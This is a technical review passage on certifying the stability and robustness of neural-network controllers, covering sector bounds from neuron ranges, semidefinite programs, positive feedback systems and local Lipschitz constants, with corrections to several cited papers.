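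The proof needs step 5 because V can decrease even as a neuron leaves its range. Take V = x₁² + 100x₂² and suppose the sectors are valid for |x₁| ≤ 2. A step from (0, 1) to (9, 0) lowers V from 100 to 81 but takes x₁ outside that range, where the LMI no longer guarantees that V decreases. *Improved Sum-of-Squares Stability Verification of Neural-Network-Based Controllers* (2025) similarly notes that a solution to its own semidefinite program over a limited set of states need not certify stability, and gives the example of the unstable system x⁺ = 2x on |x| ≤ ½. An invariant set is also necessary when a single sector covers the whole controller, as in *Local Stability and Region of Attraction Analysis for Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2025).

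Only the first layer needs an explicit check in step 5, because the deeper layers' ranges follow from the first layer's range. Extra layers therefore add rows to the LMI in step 4 but no further containment conditions.

### Sectors around an equilibrium

If the network has biases, or if the equilibrium isn't at the origin, v* will usually be nonzero. A sector through the origin is then useless for proving stability. At the equilibrium, V(x⁺) − V(x) is zero but tanh lies strictly inside the sector, so the sector term is strictly positive and the inequality fails unless the term's multiplier is zero. An offset sector avoids this because it compares the deviations of tanh's input and output from their equilibrium values, and both deviations are zero at the equilibrium.

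An offset sector is bounded by the slopes of the flattest and steepest chords from (v*, φ(v*)) to other points of the graph over the range. The table gives the formulas for tanh on [l, u]. The first three rows use lines through the origin and are the ones needed for an isolated network.

| Reference point and range | Lower slope | Upper slope | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| origin, zero inside [l, u] | smaller of tanh(l)/l and tanh(u)/u | 1 | [−1, 3] gives [0.33, 1] |
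| origin, l > 0 | tanh(u)/u | tanh(l)/l | [1, 3] gives [0.33, 0.76] |
| origin, u < 0 | tanh(l)/l | tanh(u)/u | [−3, −1] gives [0.33, 0.76] |
| (v*, tanh v*), v* inside [l, u] | smaller of the chord slopes from v* to l and to u | steepest chord from v* (1 is always safe) | v* = 1 and [0, 2] give [0.20, 0.76] |

For ranges that exclude zero, Fazlyab and colleagues give only the formula for l > 0. Applied to [−3, −1], it returns the slopes in the wrong order, with 0.76 as the lower and 0.33 as the upper. The quadratic constraint still holds, because swapping α and β does not change the product (y − αv)(y − βv). Code that tests whether α ≤ β, or that uses one of the slopes by itself, would produce errors.

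In the last row, Yin and colleagues use an upper slope of 1 in their explicit formula and note that it can be lower. At v* = 1, it can be lower even without a known range for the neuron's input, because no chord from that point to any other point of the tanh graph is steeper than about 0.82.

Offset sectors are useful when a controller has to hold a system at a chosen setpoint. *Offset-free setpoint tracking using neural network controllers* (2020) extends the theorem to a fixed nonzero reference, and the certified ellipsoid then contains starting states from which the output converges to that reference. However, changing the reference moves the equilibrium and therefore every v*. The paper describes the restriction to one fixed reference as somewhat limiting.

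ReLU behaves differently from tanh. If v* = 0 and the range extends to both sides of zero, the chord slopes are 0 on the left and 1 on the right, however short the range is. The local sector is therefore the same as the global one, and IBP does not tighten it.

No sharper analysis could change this for a ReLU network without biases. The command π(x) of such a network satisfies π(cx) = cπ(x) for every c > 0, so with a linear plant, multiplying the initial state by c multiplies the whole trajectory by c. If the system converges from all states near the origin, it therefore converges from every state, and there is no separate local behaviour for a local sector to describe.

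A range does help a ReLU neuron whose v* is positive. If l is negative, the flattest chord from (v*, v*) ends at (l, 0), and the lower slope rises from 0 to

v*/(v* − l).

With v* = 1 and l = −1, the sector is [½, 1]. If l is nonnegative, the neuron is active and its sector is [1, 1]. If v* < 0 < u, the lower slope stays at 0, but the upper slope falls to u/(u − v*).

### How wide should the range be?

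Increasing the half-width δ enlarges the set of states to which the ellipsoid is confined, leaving room for a bigger ellipsoid, but it also loosens the sectors until the LMI has no solution.

A narrower sector never makes the LMI in step 4 harder to satisfy. This isn't obvious, since changing a slope changes the matrix, and the old multipliers may no longer work. The S-lemma, the single-constraint case of the S-procedure, settles the matter. Whenever one sector contains another, there is a number μ ≥ 0 such that the wide sector's expression is at least μ times the narrow one's, for all values of v and y. For a lower slope raised from 0 to ½, for example,

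y(v − y) = 2(y − ½v)(v − y) + (v − y)²,

so μ = 2. If an LMI holds with the expression on the left and multiplier λ, it also holds with the narrow sector's expression and multiplier 2λ, because the leftover square only helps. In general, raising the lower slope from α to α′ while keeping the upper slope β gives μ = (β − α)/(β − α′).

If the LMI in step 4 is solvable for some δ, it is also solvable for any smaller δ, because shrinking δ shrinks every range that IBP computes, and with it every sector. Step 5 can always be satisfied by multiplying P and all the λᵢ by a large enough constant to make the ellipsoid fit. The workable values of δ therefore have no gaps, and bisection can find the largest one.

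The δ that gives the largest region is harder to find. In the one-state example it lies at the upper end, because the certified interval always fills the whole range. With more states it may lie anywhere below that, because a sharper sector can allow an ellipsoid with a better shape. Yin and colleagues suggest trying a grid of values and keeping the best result. Each value requires a run of IBP, which takes very little compute, and a semidefinite program, which takes more. A grid of 25 values therefore requires solving 25 semidefinite programs.

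The same scaling argument shows how fine the grid has to be. If an ellipsoid works for some δ, then scaling it by δ′/δ in every direction gives one that works for any smaller δ′. So if grid points are 10% apart, the nearest one below the ideal δ has a certified ellipsoid less than 10% smaller in each direction than the best one. At that spacing, about 25 programs cover a tenfold range of widths.

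A single δ for the whole first layer is crude, because neurons with small weights never come near the ends of their ranges. Once the program has found P, the pre-activation of neuron i can deviate by at most √(WᵢP⁻¹Wᵢᵀ), which may be well below δ. Rerunning IBP and the program with these narrower ranges can't give a worse result, because the old ellipsoid still fits and the new sectors are at least as tight.

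### An inverted pendulum

Yin and colleagues apply the method to a pendulum that a motor has to balance upright. The state consists of the angle θ and the angular velocity, and the motor can deliver at most 0.7 Nm of torque. The controller, trained by reinforcement learning, has two hidden layers of 32 tanh neurons each and no biases.

This plant is nonlinear, so the basic theorem doesn't apply directly. A second theorem allows additional nonlinear or uncertain parts in the plant if quadratic constraints describe them too. Gravity enters through sin θ, which equals θ − q, where q = θ − sin θ. When |θ| is at most 0.73 radians, q lies in the sector [0, 0.087]. The torque limit also has a local sector. IBP bounds the magnitude of the network's command by some ū, and within that bound, clipping at 0.7 Nm leaves at least a fraction 0.7/ū of the command.

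The proof uses the ranges of the neurons, the angle and the command in the same way. The ellipsoid must lie within the limits on the angle and the first layer, and IBP gives the remaining ranges. With δ = 0.1, the first-layer neurons are almost linear, since tanh(0.1)/0.1 is 0.997.

The program finds an ellipse inside both limits, and in the plotted simulations the trajectories that start in it converge. The paper draws the ellipse but doesn't give its area or the program's running time. It also has no run with global sectors, but none is needed. The sector [0, 1] includes zero control, under which an upright pendulum falls over, so it can't certify stability.

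### A vehicle, and constraints across time steps

The second example is a car following a lane at 28 m/s, with four state variables: the distance to the lane edge, the heading error and the rates of change of both. The network is the same size as before. The steering angle saturates at 30 degrees, and the analysis also allows for an unknown dynamic actuator error with a gain of up to 0.1.

Yin and colleagues use this example to test a further kind of constraint. A sector restricts the ratio Δy/Δv at each step but lets it jump about within the sector from one step to the next. A real tanh neuron can't do that freely, because its inputs and outputs all come from one smooth curve. The "off-by-one" constraint captures part of this by linking successive steps. Suppose the slope of tanh over the neuron's range lies between m and 1, and the equilibrium is at the origin. Let gₖ = vₖ − yₖ, with g₋₁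 = 0. Then for every N,

Σₖ (gₖ − gₖ₋₁)(yₖ − mvₖ) ≥ 0,

where the sum runs from step 0 to step N. To see why, note that g and y − mv both increase with v. This makes y − mv the derivative of a convex function of g, and the sum is at least that function's total change since the start, when it was at its minimum. Individual terms may be negative.

Neuron ranges are useful here too, because they give the lower slope m. Over all of tanh, m would be 0.

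| | Sectors only | Sectors and off-by-one constraints |
|---|---|---|
| Trace of P at δ = 0.6 | 4.4 | 2.9 |
| Determinant of P⁻¹ at δ = 0.6 | 3.2 × 10⁵ | 1.1 × 10⁶ |
| Largest workable δ | 0.67 | 1.4 |
| Lower slope of the first-layer sector at that δ | 0.87 | 0.63 |

The ellipsoid's volume is proportional to the square root of the determinant, so the second region is about 1.85 times as large as the first, or 17% wider on average in each of the four dimensions. The paper describes the volume as proportional to the determinant itself, which would make the second region 3.4 times as large.

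The comparison probably understates the benefit of the off-by-one constraints. Both runs use δ = 0.6, which is close to the limit for sectors alone but less than half the limit with off-by-one constraints. With these constraints, the best region may well lie at a larger δ, but the paper doesn't report a region for one.

This improvement requires a much larger program. The analysis adds one state per neuron to store gₖ₋₁, and P has to cover the added states. Not counting any states that describe the actuator error, P grows from a 4 × 4 matrix with 10 free entries to a 68 × 68 matrix with 2,346. Yin and colleagues mention the longer computation time but do not measure it.

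There is no baseline with global sectors for the car either. As with the pendulum, a certificate based on the sector [0, 1] could not exist, though for a slightly different reason. With the wheels straight, nothing in the model pulls the car back to its place in the lane, even though the car isn't unstable in that direction.

### Controllers that receive the state only now and then

The theorem assumes that the controller receives the state at every step. *Aperiodic-sampled neural network controllers with closed-loop stability verifications (extended version)* (Ma, Hu and colleagues, 2025) drops that assumption for controllers that receive measurements over a communication network. In the event-triggered scheme, a sensor checks the state every ϑ steps and transmits it only if it has changed enough since the previous transmission. In the self-triggered scheme, a prediction of the state determines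 the next transmission time in advance. Between transmissions, the controller repeats its last command.

The neuron ranges enter as before, through a chosen first-layer width, IBP and an ellipsoid that must fit inside the chosen range. The Lyapunov argument is new. V must decrease from one sampling time to the next, but not at every step, and auxiliary terms that return to the same value at each sampling time account for the behavior in between.

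The test system is again an inverted pendulum. Its controller is a network with two layers of 32 tanh neurons, trained to imitate a predictive controller. Over 800 time steps, the event-triggered scheme transmitted 739 times with ϑ = 1 and 179 times with ϑ = 4. Most of that reduction comes from checking less often, since there are only 200 checks with ϑ = 4. The trigger itself suppressed about 10% of those 200 possible transmissions. The certified ellipse shrinks as ϑ grows.

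Ma and colleagues also tried first-layer half-widths of 0.25, 0.35 and 0.45. The largest ellipse came from 0.45 in both schemes, which suggests that they stopped before the looser sectors began to outweigh the benefit of a wider range.

However, the largest event-triggered ellipse isn't a valid certificate. It uses an upper slope of 0.97 for tanh, whose slope at zero is 1. The curve lies outside that sector for |v| below about 0.3, so the constraint fails around the equilibrium. The largest self-triggered ellipse uses an upper slope of 1.03, which is valid but looser than necessary. By the S-lemma argument, a slope of 1 would allow an ellipse at least as large. If the program did worse with a slope of 1, the cause may be its stated objective, log det of a block of P, which the paper claims is convex but is not.

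### Certificates during training, and a reaction–diffusion equation

So far the network has been fixed before the analysis starts. *Imitation Learning with Stability and Safety Guarantees* (Yin, Seiler and colleagues, 2020) instead trains a network both to imitate an expert controller and to have a large certified region. IBP computes the ranges by propagating a box of permitted states through the whole network. Using this box removes the grid search over δ, but the sectors must hold over the entire box. The ellipsoid must lie inside the permitted set, so a system that starts inside the ellipsoid is certified to respect the limits as well as converge.

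Searching for the weights and P together isn't a convex problem. To make part of it convex, the method rewrites each neuron's output as

y = ½(α + β)v + ½(β − α)z.

The new variable z equals v when y = βv and −v when y = αv. It therefore lies in the sector [−1, 1], and the information about the range moves into the linear part of the network. Training alternates between adjusting the network's weights and solving a semidefinite program for the certificate. On the car, a fivefold increase in the weight given to the region of attraction raised the region's volume by about 10%, but the network followed the expert less closely.

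The semidefinite program scales as steeply with the number of neurons as the programs for isolated networks do, and the car and pendulum examples use networks with only ten neurons per layer. The alternation stops when the weights and the certificate agree approximately (the remaining mismatch is 0.17 for the pendulum), so a rigorous result for the final weights requires one more run of the ordinary analysis, which is convex once the weights are fixed.

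*Imitation Learning with Safety and L^2 Stability Certificates for Boundary Control* (Biazetto, Fiacchini and colleagues, 2025) applies this training method to a reaction–diffusion equation. The state is a profile, such as the temperature along a rod, that diffuses and also drives its own growth. The controller acts only at one end of the rod. The profile is a sum of infinitely many modes. In the example, without control, the first two modes grow and all the others decay. The network takes only the amplitudes of the first few modes as input, so a box bounding those amplitudes still determines the range of every neuron. In the two-mode case, the box is |z₁| ≤ 2 and |z₂| ≤ 40.

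The command also excites the modes that the network doesn't observe. An additional term in the Lyapunov function covers these modes, and the LMI has to leave enough margin for their effect. With two modes and a high required decay rate of 5, all the conditions held. Lowering the required rate to 0.01 enlarged the ellipse, but the check on the unobserved modes then failed. Adding a third, stable mode to the network's input and requiring a rate of 0.1 gave a larger region that passed the check. The paper shows these regions only in plots.

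The paper's theorem has two slips that matter for implementation. One printed condition requires a positive multiple of a matrix of the form MᵀM to be negative definite, which is impossible. The condition to check is a later inequality that combines this term with the rest of the LMI. The containment condition uses the half-width of the box where it should use the half-width squared. For half-widths above 1, as here, this only makes the certified region smaller than necessary, but for half-widths below 1 the ellipsoid could extend outside the box.

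Neither Biazetto and colleagues nor Ma and colleagues compare their regions of attraction with the results from global sectors. Both plants are unstable without control, so an analysis with the global sector [0, 1] would have certified no region.

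## Positive feedback systems: one sector for the whole network

The semidefinite program of Yin and colleagues has a row for every neuron because each neuron keeps its own sector. *Local Stability and Region of Attraction Analysis for Neural Network Feedback Systems*, a 2025 paper by Montazeri Hedesh, Wafi and Siami, instead uses the neuron ranges to merge these sectors into one for the whole network, from input to output. Two tests on matrices the size of the plant are then enough to prove stability. The method works only for positive systems, in which state variables that start out nonnegative stay nonnegative.

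### Aizerman's conjecture

Positive systems are common in biology and economics, where the state variables may be concentrations, populations or stocks. The plant here runs in continuous time:

ẋ = Ax + Bu, with u = Φ(m) and m = Cx.

The network Φ receives the measurement m and returns the command u.

A matrix is Metzler if its off-diagonal entries are all nonnegative. The linear system ẋ = Mx is positive exactly when M is Metzler. If one state variable reaches zero while the others are nonnegative, its rate of change is a sum of nonnegative terms, so it can't go below zero. A matrix is Hurwitz if all its eigenvalues have negative real parts. Every solution of ẋ = Mx decays to zero exactly when M is Hurwitz.

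Aizerman conjectured that a loop with a nonlinear feedback in some sector is stable if it is stable for every linear feedback u = km in that sector. This is false in general. Montazeri Hedesh and Siami (2024), in *Ensuring Both Positivity and Stability Using Sector-Bounded Nonlinearity*, mention counterexamples in which a stable equilibrium coexists with a stable oscillation. But the conjecture holds for positive systems. *The Yakubovich S-Lemma Revisited* (2022) proves this when A is Metzler, B and C are nonnegative, and the sector's lower slope is zero.

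The local version requires the sector only for measurements up to some limit. Suppose B and C have no negative entries, and

γ₁m ≤ Φ(m) ≤ γ₂m

for every nonnegative m within the limit. If A + Bγ₁C is Metzler and A + Bγ₂C is Hurwitz, then every trajectory that starts nonnegative and keeps m within the limit converges exponentially to zero. With several measurements or commands, γ₁ and γ₂ are matrices and the inequalities hold entry by entry.

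The proof is short. As long as x is nonnegative and m is within the limit,

(A + Bγ₁C)x ≤ ẋ ≤ (A + Bγ₂C)x.

The left inequality keeps x nonnegative. The matrix on the right is also Metzler, since its entries are at least as large as those on the left. For any matrix M that is both Metzler and Hurwitz, there is a row vector p of positive numbers such that every entry of pM is negative. The weighted sum V(x) = px therefore decreases along the trajectory. This Lyapunov function has one coefficient per state variable, while a quadratic one would need a matrix of them.

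### Carrying a sector through the network

The 2024 method of Montazeri Hedesh and Siami used no neuron ranges. For tanh, it multiplied the absolute values of the weight matrices together to get a matrix Γ, and took the sector from −Γ to Γ. That sector always includes zero feedback, so the method can certify only plants that are stable without a controller.

The 2025 method first runs IBP from the permitted box of measurements. It then propagates two linear bounds with no constant term, Lm ≤ v ≤ Um, on each pre-activation v through the network. At a tanh neuron with range [l, u], it first bounds tanh(v) as follows, where tanh(0)/0 is taken as 1.

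| Range | Lower bound on tanh(v) | Upper bound on tanh(v) |
|---|---|---|
| l ≥ 0 | v · tanh(u)/u | v · tanh(l)/l |
| u ≤ 0 | v · tanh(u)/u | v · tanh(l)/l |
| l < 0 < u | −\|v\| | \|v\| |

All three rules are sound. The ratio tanh(v)/v is positive and shrinks as v moves away from zero. On a positive range, it is smallest at u and largest at l. On a negative range, it is smallest at l and largest at u, but multiplying by a negative v reverses the order, so the same formulas apply. The third rule is just the inequality |tanh(v)| ≤ |v|.

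Next, the method replaces v by Lm in the lower bound and by Um in the upper bound. This is valid in the first two rows because the slopes are positive. In the third row, tanh(v) ≤ |Um| ≤ |U|m, where |U| is U with each entry replaced by its absolute value. The second inequality requires m to be nonnegative. The stability test does too, because for negative m a larger slope gives a smaller command, which swaps the two ends of the sector.

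The next layer's weights combine these bounds according to sign, as in linear bound propagation. Repeating the two steps up to the output gives γ₁ and γ₂.

If two neurons both compute tanh(m), with m in [0, 2], each output lies between 0.48m and m. When the network's output is −tanh(m) − tanh(m), propagation gives the sector [−2, −0.96], which is exact. When the output is −3 tanh(m) + tanh(m), the function is the same but propagation gives [−2.52, −0.45]. This is the dependency problem again, because propagation bounds each neuron separately and so allows one to equal m while the other equals 0.48m. With one nonnegative measurement and no biases, the sector is exact when the product of the weights has the same sign along every path from input to output, and it widens as positive and negative paths mix.

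### Ranges that cross zero

The third rule uses the range only to find out that it contains zero. A neuron with range [−0.1, 0.1] gets the same bounds as one with range [−10, 10], and those bounds also throw away the signs in L and U. Let v = m₁ − m₂, with both measurements in [0, 1]. The rule gives

−m₁ − m₂ ≤ tanh(v) ≤ m₁ + m₂,

which no longer shows that the second measurement pulls the neuron down.

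It is possible to do better at practically no cost. Write a for tanh(l)/l. On the whole range, tanh(v) is at most the larger of v and av, so a valid upper bound keeps the positive coefficients of U as they are and multiplies the negative ones by a. The lower bound likewise keeps the negative coefficients of L and multiplies the positive ones by tanh(u)/u. In the example this gives

0.76m₁ − m₂ ≤ tanh(v) ≤ m₁ − 0.76m₂.

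So zero-crossing neurons gain little from their ranges because of the rule the paper chose, and a different rule could give them tighter sectors through the origin. With a single nonnegative measurement m and no biases, the first layer has no such neurons, since each pre-activation is a fixed multiple of m. They can still occur in deeper layers.

### A two-state example

In the paper's example, A has the rows (−7, 5) and (6, 1), B is the column (1, 2) and C is the row (1, 1), so m = x₁ + x₂. With linear feedback u = km, the closed-loop matrix has the rows

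(k − 7, k + 5)
(2k + 6, 2k + 1).

The matrix is Metzler for k ≥ −3. Its determinant is −37 − 29k, which is positive for k below −37/29, or about −1.276, and the trace is negative there too. The stable sector is therefore [−3, −1.276]. It excludes k = 0, since the plant is unstable by itself.

Montazeri Hedesh, Wafi and Siami trained a network on data from a conventional PID controller. The network's output stays in the stable sector for m up to 12.2, where the propagated sector reaches −1.276. The propagated sector is therefore almost as tight as the network's actual sector, as one would expect if most paths through the network had negative weight products.

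That doesn't make every state with m ≤ 12.2 safe, because m can rise before it falls. At the upper end of the stable sector, the weights in V have to be proportional to p = (5, 12). (Exactly at that end V only stays constant, so the range must strictly be slightly smaller.) Since 5m ≤ V ≤ 12m, m can never exceed 12/5 of its initial value. The paper rounds 5/12 to 0.42, multiplies by 12.2 and certifies all nonnegative states with x₁ + x₂ ≤ 5.12. The unrounded ratio gives 5.08, so the published limit is slightly too large.

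The same proof gives a larger safe set. V never increases, and m is at most V/5, so every nonnegative state with 5x₁ + 12x₂ ≤ 61 is safe. This triangle extends to 12.2 along the x₁ axis, compared with 5.1 for the earlier set, and has 2.4 times the area.

The paper also has a Lyapunov variant, which solves an LMI for a quadratic function xᵀPx, where P has rows (0.1235, 0.1323) and (0.1323, 0.3919). The variant then searches for the largest ellipse on which this function still decreases, and reports xᵀPx ≤ 32. But it checks the decrease at sampled points on the boundary, which isn't a proof because the function could increase between samples. Even a complete check of the boundary would show only that trajectories stay inside the ellipse, not that they converge.

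The sector can't fill this gap for the whole ellipse, which extends past m = 12.2 to m ≈ 16. It can do so without sampling for the smaller ellipse xᵀPx ≤ 18.3. With the published P, the function decreases for every feedback slope from −3 to −1.276, and nonnegative states in this smaller ellipse have m below 12.2.

| Set of nonnegative starting states | Area | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ + x₂ ≤ 5.12, as published | 13 | sector proof, apart from the rounding |
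| 5x₁ + 12x₂ ≤ 61 | 31 | sector proof |
| xᵀPx ≤ 18.3 | 48 | sector proof with the published P |
| xᵀPx ≤ 32, as published | 84 | sampled boundary points |

The published ellipse covers 6.4 times the area of the published triangle, but only about 1.7 times the area of the best set with a proof. The larger ellipse may well be correct. If the network's output reaches −1.276m at m = 12.2, the closed loop has a second equilibrium near (3.8, 8.4). At that point xᵀPx is about 38, so that equilibrium would lie outside the ellipse.

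### The quadratic-constraint baseline

The paper gives a running time of 0.0005 seconds for the whole-network sector, 1.03 seconds for the method of Yin and colleagues and 5.45 seconds for the Lyapunov variant. The whole-network sector is about 2,000 times as fast as the method of Yin and colleagues. The paper concludes that both of its methods beat quadratic constraints in region size and computation, but the Lyapunov variant takes about five times as long as the method of Yin and colleagues.

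The baseline's ellipse reaches only about 3.9 along the x₂ axis, against 5.1 for the triangle, but it covers some states with one positive and one negative coordinate, which the positivity argument leaves out. The paper doesn't give the range width δ used for this ellipse or mention a search over widths. A small δ forces a small ellipse, so tuning δ might have made the baseline's region considerably larger. It would also have made the baseline look even slower, since a grid of 25 widths would have taken about 26 seconds at the reported speed.

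In a later comparison, *Delay-Independent Safe Control with Neural Networks* (Montazeri and Siami, 2025) applies the whole-network sector to a three-state plant with uncertain parameters and delays. Positivity helps because the stability test doesn't depend on the length of the delay if the delayed part of the loop has no negative entries at the lower end of the sector. The test took about 0.00005 seconds. A quadratic-constraint program took 2.22 seconds with a time step of 0.01 seconds and a delay of 0.07 seconds, and found no certificate when the time step and delay were both ten times as long.

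As printed, though, that program can't succeed. It gives the equation that defines the delay a fixed positive weight, but the LMI's matrix can't be negative definite unless that weight is negative. The code presumably differs from the text, since it did find one certificate, but its failure in the other case is weak evidence about quadratic constraints in general.

An example with two or three state variables also cannot establish that the method scales. The sector could become too wide in a large network with many measurements, where positive and negative paths mix and many ranges cross zero. The test fails if the sector's upper end rises above the stability limit. Speed is unlikely to be the obstacle, because propagation takes only a few matrix products per layer.

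### Biases and signs

The networks in these examples have no biases, because a sector through the origin can't contain a nonzero output at m = 0. Montazeri and Siami allow biases if the measurements stay away from zero. For a single measurement between m₋ and m₊, a positive bias b satisfies

(b/m₊)m ≤ b ≤ (b/m₋)m.

The upper slope grows without bound as m₋ approaches zero, so this analysis can't show that the system converges to the origin. With several measurements, the printed rule appears to apply the full slope to each one, which is invalid. For example, when two measurements are at their common maximum, the rule gives 2b as a lower bound on b.

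Another way to deal with biases is to shift the coordinates so that the equilibrium is at zero. The neurons then need offset sectors like those of Yin and colleagues, and "nonnegative" means that every state variable starts at or above its equilibrium value.

Uncertain plant parameters are easier to handle. Montazeri Hedesh, Wafi and colleagues (2025) study them together with an unknown sector in *Robust Stability Analysis of Positive Lur'e System with Neural Network Feedback*. Raising any entry of a Metzler matrix can't move its rightmost eigenvalue to the left, so if each plant parameter lies in an interval, it is enough to run the Metzler test with all the lowest values and the Hurwitz test with all the highest.

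The sign conditions are harder to avoid, because they limit how strong the controller's negative feedback can be. In the two-state example, feedback with k = −4 easily stabilizes the plant but fails the Metzler test. Some plants, such as the inverted pendulum with angle and angular velocity as its state, can't pass both tests with any controller. A positive angle can shrink only while the velocity is negative, so a controller that brings the pendulum upright has to drive the state out of the positive quadrant.

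## Local Lipschitz bounds: limiting activation slopes by neuron range

Another way to prove that an output stays acceptable is to bound how fast it can change. A number L is a Lipschitz constant of f on a set X if

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L|x − x′| for all x and x′ in X,

where |·| is ordinary Euclidean length. The constant is global if X contains every possible input and local if X is smaller. Finding the smallest such L is NP-hard for neural networks, so practical methods look for an upper bound on it. Neuron ranges tighten that bound because an activation function may be much flatter, or much closer to a straight line, on its range than it is elsewhere.

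### From a constant to a certified radius

Suppose the output must stay at or above a threshold and exceeds it by a margin m at the input x₀. Moving the input a distance r lowers the output by at most Lr, so the requirement holds everywhere within m/L of x₀. If L is valid only on a box of half-width h around x₀, the certified radius is the smaller of m/L and h.

Suppose f(x) = ReLU(x + 2) + ReLU(x − 2) and we require f ≥ 1 around x₀ = 0. Since f(0) = 2, the margin is 1. Above x = 2 both neurons are active and f has slope 2, so the best global Lipschitz constant is 2, which certifies a radius of 0.5. On [−1, 1] only the first neuron is active, so f(x) = x + 2, the local constant is 1, and the certified radius is 1. This is the largest possible radius, because f falls below 1 when x < −1.

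For a classifier, the margin is the gap between the highest score and the runner-up, and the radius is that gap divided by √2·L, because the difference between two scores can change by up to √2 times the change in the score vector. Bounding the Lipschitz constant of each score difference directly is never worse, but it takes a separate computation for every wrong class.

### The matrix inequality for one hidden layer

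*Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues, 2019) presents LipSDP, which finds such constants with a semidefinite program whose constraints compare two inputs. Let f(x) = Uφ(Wx + b) + c be a network with one hidden layer, with v = Wx + b and y = φ(v), and let Δ now denote the change in a quantity between two inputs x and x′. The biases cancel, so Δv = WΔx and Δf = UΔy.

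If every chord of neuron i's activation function has a slope between αᵢ and βᵢ, then

(Δyᵢ − αᵢΔvᵢ)(βᵢΔvᵢ − Δyᵢ) ≥ 0.

The claim to prove is |UΔy|² ≤ ρ|Δx|², which makes √ρ a Lipschitz constant. By the S-procedure, it is enough to find multipliers λᵢ ≥ 0 such that

ρ|Δx|² − |UΔy|² − Σᵢ λᵢ(Δyᵢ − αᵢΔvᵢ)(βᵢΔvᵢ − Δyᵢ) ≥ 0

for all Δx and Δy. After substituting WΔx for Δv, this says that the matrix with block rows

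(ρI + Wᵀ diag(αᵢβᵢλᵢ)W, −½Wᵀ diag((αᵢ + βᵢ)λᵢ))
(−½ diag((αᵢ + βᵢ)λᵢ)W, diag(λᵢ) − UᵀU)

is positive semidefinite. It is linear in ρ and the λᵢ, so minimizing ρ is an SDP.

In the example, the global slopes are 0 and 1 for both neurons. The program returns ρ = 4 with both multipliers equal to 4, and the proof is the identity

4Δx² − (Δy₁ + Δy₂)² = 4Δy₁(Δx − Δy₁) + 4Δy₂(Δx − Δy₂) + (2Δx − Δy₁ − Δy₂)² + 2(Δy₁ − Δy₂)².

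This gives the global constant of 2 regardless of the biases, since they do not appear in the program. The biases affect the result only when the analysis uses neuron ranges.

### What a range does to the slopes

LipSDP computes a global Lipschitz bound. Hashemi, Ruths and Fazlyab (2020) made it local in *Certifying Incremental Quadratic Constraints for Neural Networks via Convex Optimization* by taking the slope bounds αᵢ and βᵢ from the neuron's range. Both inputs lie in X, so both pre-activations lie in [l, u], and αᵢ and βᵢ only need to bound the slopes of chords between points in that interval.

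| Neuron | Range | Lowest slope | Highest slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, active | l ≥ 0 | 1 | 1 |
| ReLU, inactive | u ≤ 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ReLU, unstable | l < 0 < u | 0 | 1 |
| tanh | [−1, 1] | 0.42 | 1 |
| tanh | [1, 3] | 0.01 | 0.42 |

For tanh, the slope at v is 1 − tanh²(v), so it is lowest at the end of the range farther from zero. The highest slope is 1 if the range contains zero, and otherwise it is the slope at the end nearer zero. These slope bounds are looser than the sectors used for controllers, because a sector only has to contain the chords from one reference point. On [−1, 1], the lower slope bound is 0.42, while the lower sector bound is 0.76.

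In the example, the ranges on [−1, 1] give Δy₁ = Δx and Δy₂ = 0, so substitution gives Δf = Δx and ρ = 1. As in DeepSDP, a program that keeps the stable neurons needs very large multipliers to get close to ρ = 1. With both multipliers at 100, the certified constant is 1.01.

Raising the lowest slope tightens the bound only where the neurons' contributions partly cancel. For f(x) = tanh(x + ½) − tanh(x − ½) on [−½, ½], the neuron ranges are [0, 1] and [−1, 0]. Each slope therefore lies between 0.42 and 1, and their difference is at most 0.58 in size, which is the exact local Lipschitz constant. With global slopes, the program's bound is at least 1. If the neurons were added instead, the ranges would not improve the bound, because each neuron can still reach slope 1.

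With global slopes, LipSDP can't give a bound smaller than the norm of the product of all the weight matrices, because global slopes allow every neuron to have slope 1 at once. The true constant can be smaller than this norm. For example, ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) equals x, so its constant is 1, but the product of its weights is 2. Fazlyab and colleagues treat the norm as a lower bound on the true constant, and conclude that their bounds for networks trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, are almost exact. Their bounds are close to the norm, so LipSDP is doing about as well as it can with global slopes, but the true constant may still be much smaller.

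### A correction to LipSDP

The derivation above gives each neuron its own multiplier. The original LipSDP paper offered this version (LipSDP-Neuron), a coarser one with a single multiplier per layer (LipSDP-Layer), and a supposedly sharper one that also coupled pairs of neurons (LipSDP-Network). *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds* (Pauli, Koch and colleagues, 2020) showed by counterexample that LipSDP-Network is wrong.

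DeepSDP's pair constraints are valid because they compare two neurons at the same input, and so use one chord of the activation graph. LipSDP-Network applied the same inequality to differences:

(Δyᵢ − Δyⱼ)(Δyᵢ − Δyⱼ − Δvᵢ + Δvⱼ) ≤ 0.

This compares two different chords, whose slopes need not be related. Let one ReLU neuron move from −1.5 to 0, which leaves its output unchanged, while another moves from 0 to 1, which raises its output by 1. The left-hand side is then (−1)(−1.5) = 1.5, which is positive. (In the scaling that Pauli and colleagues use, their expression comes to −3 rather than the printed −2, but either value refutes the lemma.)

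In the network ReLU(x + 2) − ReLU(x), both pre-activations change by Δx, so the false constraint reduces to (Δy₁ − Δy₂)² ≤ 0. This implies that the output is constant, although it rises from 0 at x = −2 to 2 at x = 0. Pauli and colleagues built a similar network from two tanh neurons that closely approximates a cosine, and the coupled program certified arbitrarily small Lipschitz constants for it.

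Their corrected theorem allows only diagonal multiplier matrices, with one multiplier per neuron and no coupling. *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (2025) explicitly adopts this restriction. The review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (July 2026) still takes its multiplier set from the refuted lemma, so anyone implementing LipSDP should check which version they are copying.

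There are other valid ways to couple ReLU neurons. *Local Lipschitz Constant Computation of ReLU-FNNs* (2023) uses the fact that y and y − v are never negative, so the product of any two such terms is nonnegative even if the terms come from different neurons.

### Choosing the box

A larger box leaves room for a larger radius but can only raise the local constant. In the example, with margin 1:

| Half-width h | Local constant L | m/L | Certified radius |
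|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

At h = 3 both neurons are unstable, and the local constant is no better than the global one. The best half-width is the h that equals m/L(h). Bisection finds it by solving one semidefinite program per step.

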